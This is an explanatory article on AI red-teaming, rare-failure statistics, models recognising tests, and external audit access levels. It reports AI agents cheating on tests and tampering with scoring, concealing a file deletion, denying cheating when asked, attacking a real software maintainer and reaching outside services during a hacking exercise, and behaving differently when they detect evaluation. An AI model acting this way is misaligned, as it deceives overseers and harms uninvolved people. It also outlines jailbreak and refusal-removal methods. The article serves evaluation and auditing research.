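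Members of the public red-teamed AI models in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Each participant got 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, which ranged from extracting hidden information to making a model state falsehoods. Participants didn't know which company's model they were using. According to Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models, and judges accepted about 2,700 of these as successful. Participants were especially good at getting models to assert bad mathematics, succeeding in about three quarters of the attempts they submitted. The event showed how easily ordinary people could make the models of 2023 go wrong, but 50 minutes is too short to investigate anything complicated.

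Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, now runs much larger competitions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 red-teamers and 5.7 million attempts for a challenge in November 2026. About 157,000 attempts (2.8%) succeeded. They all came from 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, who averaged 133 successes each. Such competitions seem to work partly by finding the few people who are good at breaking models. Prize money helps keep them participating, and Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million since September 2024.

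Automated red-teaming uses one model to attack another. In an early demonstration, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Even with no special training for the questioning model, 3.7% of the questions, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

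The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for getting offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but over three quarters of its questions were variations on a single theme. A developer who looked only at the success rate would think this version was ten times as good at finding problems, but it may have found fewer kinds of problem.

Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers, which lets the company's team test far more than it could by hand. Testers can repeat an automated attack thousands of times to estimate how often a failure occurs. The main limit is the scoring, because someone has to notice a type of harm before they can set up a tool to count it. Perez and colleagues' classifier, for example, detected offensive language, so it would not have flagged a polite answer that gave the wrong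 dose of a medicine.

### What Microsoft found in 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One of its main findings is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Researchers can calculate inputs that defeat a model, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model. Real attackers mostly write prompts by hand instead.

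Many of the weaknesses were in the software around the model. An outdated component in a video-processing application could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources. This well-known type of flaw had nothing to do with AI, and a team that tested only the model would have missed it. The company updated the component and cut it off from the network.

In another operation, a model that accepts text and images usually refused illegal requests in writing but often complied when they came through the image input. The developers had evidently trained it much better on text than on images. The team also built a prototype of an automated phone scam by connecting a language model to speech software, both readily available. The prototype shows that such a scam is technically possible, but not how many people would fall for it.

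Some results were reassuring. Microsoft had post-trained its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three are widely spoken and have plenty of text to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume that refusals would carry over as well to languages with less text.

A company selected these examples from its own products, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of flaw is. They illustrate the range of flaws a red team can find when it is free to examine a whole system.

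### Comparing the models of 2026

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. The company collects attacks for its tests through its public red-teaming competitions. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but publishes every result.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the software that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

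| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too big to be chance, but differences between neighbouring places mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may be nearly as good as GPT-6.2 Astra or hardly better than the best Gemini 4 model. The order also depends on which hazard is tested. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in material they were reading.

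These percentages also can't be applied to other tests of cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that it had given cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A Chinese news story, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. While measuring hacking skill, the institute also learned by accident how persistent one model was. It had mistakenly made a task impossible, but the model kept trying. Eventually the model ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alarm.

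*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier US government audit of the same benchmark had found cheating in only 0.3% of its records. The two studies covered different models and calculated the rate of cheating differently. If a model attempts 100 tasks, passes 40 and cheats on 15 of those 40, it has cheated in 15% of its runs but 37.5% of its passes. When Dreadnode told the models not to cheat and said they would fail if they did, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

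In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is a useful measure because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system can be made unbreakable, and that defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. A cost of $300 might deter a bored teenager, but it would not deter a criminal gang.

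Identical tests can also reveal when a developer has ignored an old finding. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which means the weakness was already known but had not been fixed.

### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether AI red-teaming is "security theatre", like airport checks that make passengers feel safer without stopping attackers. They examined exercises by AI companies and a large body of research, and found that people used "red-teaming" to mean very different activities. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in whether they tested a model or a whole product. They also differed in who did the testing, with what resources, and in what the organisers disclosed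 or fixed afterwards.

Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may be using it well in private, but they object to treating it as an answer to every risk. If a developer announces only that experts red-teamed its model, the public can't tell whether three people spent a weekend on it or 100 people spent three months. The public also can't tell whether the experts found serious problems, or whether anyone fixed them. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer about each exercise, such as what it is for and who will see the results.

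Practitioners concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues cite the paper when they write that red-teaming alone is no "panacea", and they want outside bodies to set thresholds and hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism but defend some of the variety in red-teaming practice. They argue that a chatbot for people in distress and a video processor need different testers and methods, and that rigid frameworks are too restrictive. Their case studies support this, since a standard procedure designed for chatbots would probably not have found the outdated video component.

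That is a convincing defence of red-teaming as a way to find problems, but it doesn't justify vague announcements, because a company can vary its methods and still say what they were. Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer might publish, including the versions tested, the dates, the testers' backgrounds and examples that changed a decision, but they leave the choice to the developer. The one good reason to withhold some details is that publishing a working attack would help people use it. That reason doesn't apply to the number of testers or the time they had.

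Some parts of red-teaming have become more uniform. Where possible, Microsoft describes its attacks using terms from two public catalogues maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit, so that other security teams can understand them. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, though the Act itself doesn't specify how many testers they need or how long the testing should last. Along with its leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that at least some developers already use.

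The leaderboards have gone furthest towards standardising red-teaming, because they put every model through the same test. But they mainly standardise checks for known hazards, which was the easiest part. Open-ended exploration of the kind that uncovered GPT-4o's voice imitation still varies from company to company. In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues listed among the field's open questions how to standardise red-teaming so that organisations can clearly communicate their methods and findings. Severity ratings are also hard to compare, since a problem that one company's testers call "high" risk might be "medium" on another's scale.

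## What a test result does and does not establish

Even if every red team described its work the same way, readers would still have to decide what the results mean. One bad answer establishes that a failure is possible. Estimating how often it happens, or showing that it is rarer than some limit, requires many trials and an assumption about how those trials relate to real use.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. One such run would have been enough to prove that this could happen. Nine in 43 is a rate of 21%, and if the runs were independent,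 the true rate was probably between 11% and 35%. That rate applies to the test conditions, in which the model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. It is very little evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

Red-teaming mainly establishes that failures are possible, not how often they occur, because red-teamers pick prompts they expect to work and change them after each answer. The share of attempts that succeed depends on the attackers as well as the model. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, and more skilled attackers would presumably have done better against the same models. A red team that finds nothing has shown only that certain people failed with certain methods in the time they had, which is worth knowing if those people are good at breaking models.

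### The rule of three

To show that a failure is rare, a tester needs a long run of trials without one. Let p be the probability that the model fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

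p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 43 of UK AISI's runs had been free of failures, the limit would still have been about 7%.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If users then send 100 million similar requests a day, the result is compatible with as many as 30,000 failures a day.

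| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Most failures per day in 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number could also be zero. The 95% means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the failure seemed before the test.

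Whether 30,000 failures a day would matter depends on the kind of failure. That limit is low enough if the failures are clumsy jokes, but far too high to be useful if they are working instructions for a nerve agent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use handle billions a day. A developer aiming for one failure in a million, as safety engineers sometimes do, would need three million trials without a failure.

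If exactly one of the 10,000 trials fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 3 in 10,000 to about 4.7 in 10,000. That one failure barely changes the estimate of the rate, but it proves that the failure can happen.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test inputs resemble real ones, nobody adapts their behaviour to the model, and the model stays the same. Real tests often break all four assumptions.

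Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts that the developer ran 100 times each. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the repetitions add nothing. The developer has really done 100 trials, and the upper limit is 3%. Most cases are somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per prompt and ρ measures how alike the results for the same prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 trials are worth about 920, and the limit is 0.33%, eleven times the original figure. Prompts that a language model has written as variations on one another have the same problem, even though no two of them are identical.

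Test inputs can also differ from real ones. Suppose one real request in 100 comes late in a very long conversation, and the developer tested only short ones. The clean result then gives no information about long conversations, however many short ones are tested. If the model failed on all of those late requests, there would be a million failures a day. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but note that this doesn't account for changes in what people ask over time.

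Random trials will probably miss a very rare prompt that gets a dangerous answer, but an adaptive attacker can search for it. Once someone finds it, they can reuse it and post it online for others. The rule of three puts an upper bound on the average failure rate over all prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The cost of a break-in, which FAR.AI measured, is therefore a more useful figure for attacks.

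Finally, test results can go out of date because the model changes. A developer may retrain it or rewrite its standing instructions, and the builder of a product may connect it to new tools. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, results from the week before that showed no problems were out of date. Results can also go out of date when people find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities after release.

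### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from a test that produces no dangerous answers. A prompt that the model refuses may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer if sent again. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester who only counts dangerous answers treats a prompt with a one-in-1,000 chance and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance as equally safe.

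Researchers can sometimes measure how likely a bad answer is without waiting for the model to give one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they can choose one dangerous sentence and calculate how likely the model is to write it in reply to each prompt. This makes even a probability of one in 100 million easy to measure.

The method looks at how these probabilities behave among the riskiest prompts. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score,

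ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ should fall in roughly a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. If this share is 1/n, then

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where k = −1/a and c = e^(b/a). Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, and then extend the line to a much larger number of prompts.

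The following invented example, based on a test of 1,000 prompts, shows what such a forecast looks like.

| How unusual the prompt is | Chance of a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If the most effective of 1,000 prompts produces an unwanted response about one time in 10,000, a tester who sends each prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that the most effective of 10,000 prompts will produce one about one time in 100, and the most effective of 100,000 about one time in ten.

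To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their forecasts of the single worst query's elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4.

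They report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method therefore seems to work well most of the time and occasionally fail badly. It forecast too low a probability, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

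These forecasts covered one fixed sentence per substance, but a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its attempts were correct 75% of the time. They also found that at a large enough scale, some user was likely to get harmful information even when no single query worked often.

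The method also applies to misbehaviour that no attacker provokes. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a company might give to a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad answer, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. The advantage is small, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its actions.

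The forecasts depend on ten data points, so a slightly different test set can change them a good deal. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects 100 million requests a day would have to extrapolate by five. They think the method should extend that far, but generating enough queries to check would have been too expensive. The method accounts only for the difference in scale between testing and real use. It still assumes that test queries come from the same source as real ones and that attackers don't adapt.

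### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness occurs when a model detects that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This undermines the assumption that test inputs resemble real ones. Even if a developer copies real requests almost perfectly, the results could be misleading if the model detects one unrealistic detail.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. The institute called the finding encouraging but not sufficient, since it had tested a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

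The institute met the same difficulty when it investigated the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had attempted to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation, adding more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet when they stopped and asked it, it usually answered correctly that attacking would harm a real person. Most of the other models they tested showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Tests that ask a model what it thinks is right can therefore mislead, because the answer may be sincere and correct but still not predict what the model does in the middle of a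 long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. However, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its good behaviour in only 2% of runs, and the later models considered this far more often. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. The common defence of imperfect tests, that they can at least compare one version of a model with the next, therefore holds only if both versions are equally likely to recognise the test.

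OpenAI's models went in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's clean result was therefore a poor guide to its successors. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, though, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the statement that its tool results were fabricated. A model might attack more readily in an environment it classes as fake than on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously in such cases. That advice seems sound, because in July Mythos 5 concluded that a real person was simulated.

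Other evidence suggests that tests can make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In each situation, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for shifted their performance substantially, up or down depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

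Evaluation awareness can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it treats a hacking exercise as a test of restraint, or worse if it treats the exercise as a test of hacking skill. A developer therefore can't correct for this bias by adding a fixed safety margin to every score.

Models may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and the rest were unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. The user's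 identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about equally often. Some individuals had a larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence fell by 5 points. Her name also lowered the stated confidence of 22 of the 24 models tested from several companies, and the drop was significant in 16 of them.

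Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in this behaviour, and they don't know what causes it. Their concern is that many safety tests use invented names and companies, and so would miss anything a model does only for real ones. The models also rarely mentioned the user or a test in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older model, had mentioned the user in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although their answers still shifted. (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.)

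This seems to conflict with UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's newer models voice more suspicion of tests. But one study used short questions and the other used long hacking exercises, which give a model much more to be suspicious about. UK AISI also had the models' full reasoning, while Transluce had only summaries for some of them. Either way, a developer that finds no remarks about tests in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the model treated the situation as real.

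*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Sampling models in real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that testing environments can't be trusted on their own. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he wants evaluators to collect samples of a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". This might mean reading a random selection of the conversations or tasks the model handles for ordinary users.

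Such a sample would satisfy several assumptions, because its requests are real, include those of attackers who have adapted, and go to the version of the model that people are using. The rule of three still applies, so a reviewer who reads 10,000 conversations and finds no failures gets the same upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. That limit now applies to actual use during the period the sample covers, provided the reviewer would recognise a failure.

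Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". His objection is strongest for rare and severe harms. If a sample of last week's conversations showed that a model had helped someone with a biological weapon, the discovery would come far too late. For milder or more gradual harms, such as flattery, finding a problem within days is much better than finding it after a year.

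Jones and colleagues' method might narrow the disagreement. They suggest applying it to live traffic, where the highest elicitation probability among recent queries would show how close a model has come to a bad behaviour before it happens. This would give the early warning Steinhardt wants, but only for behaviours someone has already chosen to monitor. A small trial release is another compromise. It exposes fewer people, but it helps only if the developer measures the right thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o showed.

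### When a clean result is good evidence

Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. If that is right, a developer can't call a hazard unlikely merely because its tests didn't find it.

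It would be an overreaction to conclude that clean results are worthless. How much one is worth depends on how likely the test was to reveal the hazard if the hazard existed. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks a dangerous skill, and a test for it comes back clean. If the test would have detected the skill 90% of the time and never raises false alarms, the probability that the model has it falls to

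0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9%.

If a test would detect an existing problem only 10% of the time and it finds nothing, the probability that the problem exists falls only from 50% to 47%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

One way to estimate a test's detection rate is to check whether it finds known failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

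The second clean result is much better evidence than the first would have been, because the search covered far more and found all four known incidents when checked. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident might have been harder to find.

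Clean test results are most informative when the model has a narrow use. For example, a hospital might want a model to sort incoming messages by urgency. It runs the model on 30,000 past messages, chosen at random from different patients, and doctors check the results and find no dangerous mistakes. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous mistakes is then 0.01%. If the hospital receives 50 messages a day, that means at most about one dangerous mistake every 200 days on average, which the hospital can compare with its own staff's record. The result is likely to hold in real use because the test messages are real, patients have little reason to attack the system, and the model's mistakes probably don't depend on whether it suspects a test. The hospital should still keep checking a sample of new messages, and repeat the whole test if its supplier replaces the model.

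## What an external auditor examines and how much access the work takes

A hospital that tests a model on its own messages knows how the model performed on them. But it has to take the supplier's word for most other things, such as whether the supplier's staff saw dangerous behaviour during training or left bad results out of the published report. An external auditor can check these things on behalf of people who can't.

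### Checking claims and looking for hazards

An external audit consists of an independent party, stated criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The criteria might come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy. Without them, an outsider may learn a great deal about a model but can't say whether the developer has passed. The evidence has to go beyond what anyone can find online, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes deep, secure access to non-public information in its definition of auditing.

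Verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, differs from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing a model or the organisation behind it. Suppose a developer reports that it ran 10,000 trials and saw no dangerous answers. To verify this, an auditor would check the records to see whether the developer tested the version that users get, whether it discarded an earlier batch of trials that contained failures, and how many different prompts it used. If the developer only repeated a few prompts many times, the clean result is much weaker evidence than it looks, and the auditor would have learned this without running new tests.

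Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Such an audit has a natural end, because a developer makes a limited number of claims. Another advantage is that the developer has to make claims precise enough to be proved false.

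Looking for unknown hazards is more like red-teaming, and it is never finished. An auditor who skips it is likely to miss the same hazards the developer missed. Someone might have confirmed every test result for OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and still missed the sycophancy, because no test measured it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs, and to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked.

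### Auditing a model and auditing a company

An audit of one model can be accurate and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

The auditor may examine the public chatbot while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. After the audit, the company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool, making the same weights behave differently. Combining parts that are each safe may also create an unsafe system. If the company guards its public interface well but stores the weights carelessly, a thief could run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested.

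To avoid these errors, an auditor of a whole company looks at its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Records of how the company used its chips can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Governance covers who decides on a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff follow the written procedures. Much of this is ordinary investigative work, such as reading minutes and interviewing people.

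An auditor who examines a company still learns little about how a particular customer uses its model. Brundage and colleagues accept this and expect other assessments to cover high-risk uses, such as those in hospitals.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in depth, so saying that a company "passed an audit" is nearly meaningless without more detail. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether good or bad. For example, an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

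| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that take sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
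| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, safety documents, interviews across the company | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, records and staff | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
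| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | The company has kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, repeats a sample of the company's tests, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. These steps are enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but probably not determined fraud. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think countries might need it to verify a treaty on AI.

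They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

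Moving up the levels helps an auditor guard against a company's mistakes and lies more than against hazards the company doesn't know about. Even at AAL-3, the remaining doubts include unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. An auditor could confirm that a company had done everything it promised and still, like the company, fail to foresee what the model would do.

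### Four kinds of access

What an auditor can learn about a model depends partly on how much access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, attacks written by hand, automated trial and error |
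| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further | Calculated attacks, study of the model's internal workings, removal of its refusals |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results and help from staff | Tracing a problem to the data or decision that caused it |

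Activations are the numbers a network's units produce as they process an input. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the weights but can't copy them.

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three kinds. An auditor could have all of a model's weights without knowing what data the developer trained it on, or could read all the company's files without ever querying the model.

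### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that outside audits of leading private models had mostly relied on black-box access. They objected that an auditor who can only query a model has to guess which of the endless possible inputs might cause trouble.

White-box access makes the search for dangerous prompts less dependent on guesswork. An auditor can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the output for a small change in the input. The auditor can then use the gradient to choose which changes to try, instead of relying on trial and error with queries alone. Gradient-based search works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Researchers have adapted it to text, and the resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

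Black-box access also prevents an auditor from testing the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the auditor learns that the filter worked on those questions but not what the model would have written without it. This matters if someone later defeats the filter or steals the weights. An auditor who can train the model further can remove its refusals and measure the skills they hid, which narrows the elicitation gap.

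A third difficulty is that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only outputs may be unable to tell this from a real repair.

Evidence from inside a model can sometimes support a claim that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect answers and look for bias. Access to the model's activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to detect whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, though a better classifier might succeed.

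Access to documents and data also helps auditors. Outside researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexually abusive material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can spend time on different ones.

Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on a freely downloadable model and then trying them on the private ones. These attacks show how useful gradients are, but also that an auditor limited to queries can sometimes use another model's gradients instead. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Their title, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits," is therefore easier to defend than a claim that black-box audits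 are worthless.

Evaluation awareness has since strengthened the case for white-box access. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need this access because a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could appear harmless throughout an evaluation. Such a model may have less control over its activations than over what it writes, though an auditor would still have to know how to interpret those activations.

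### The auditing game

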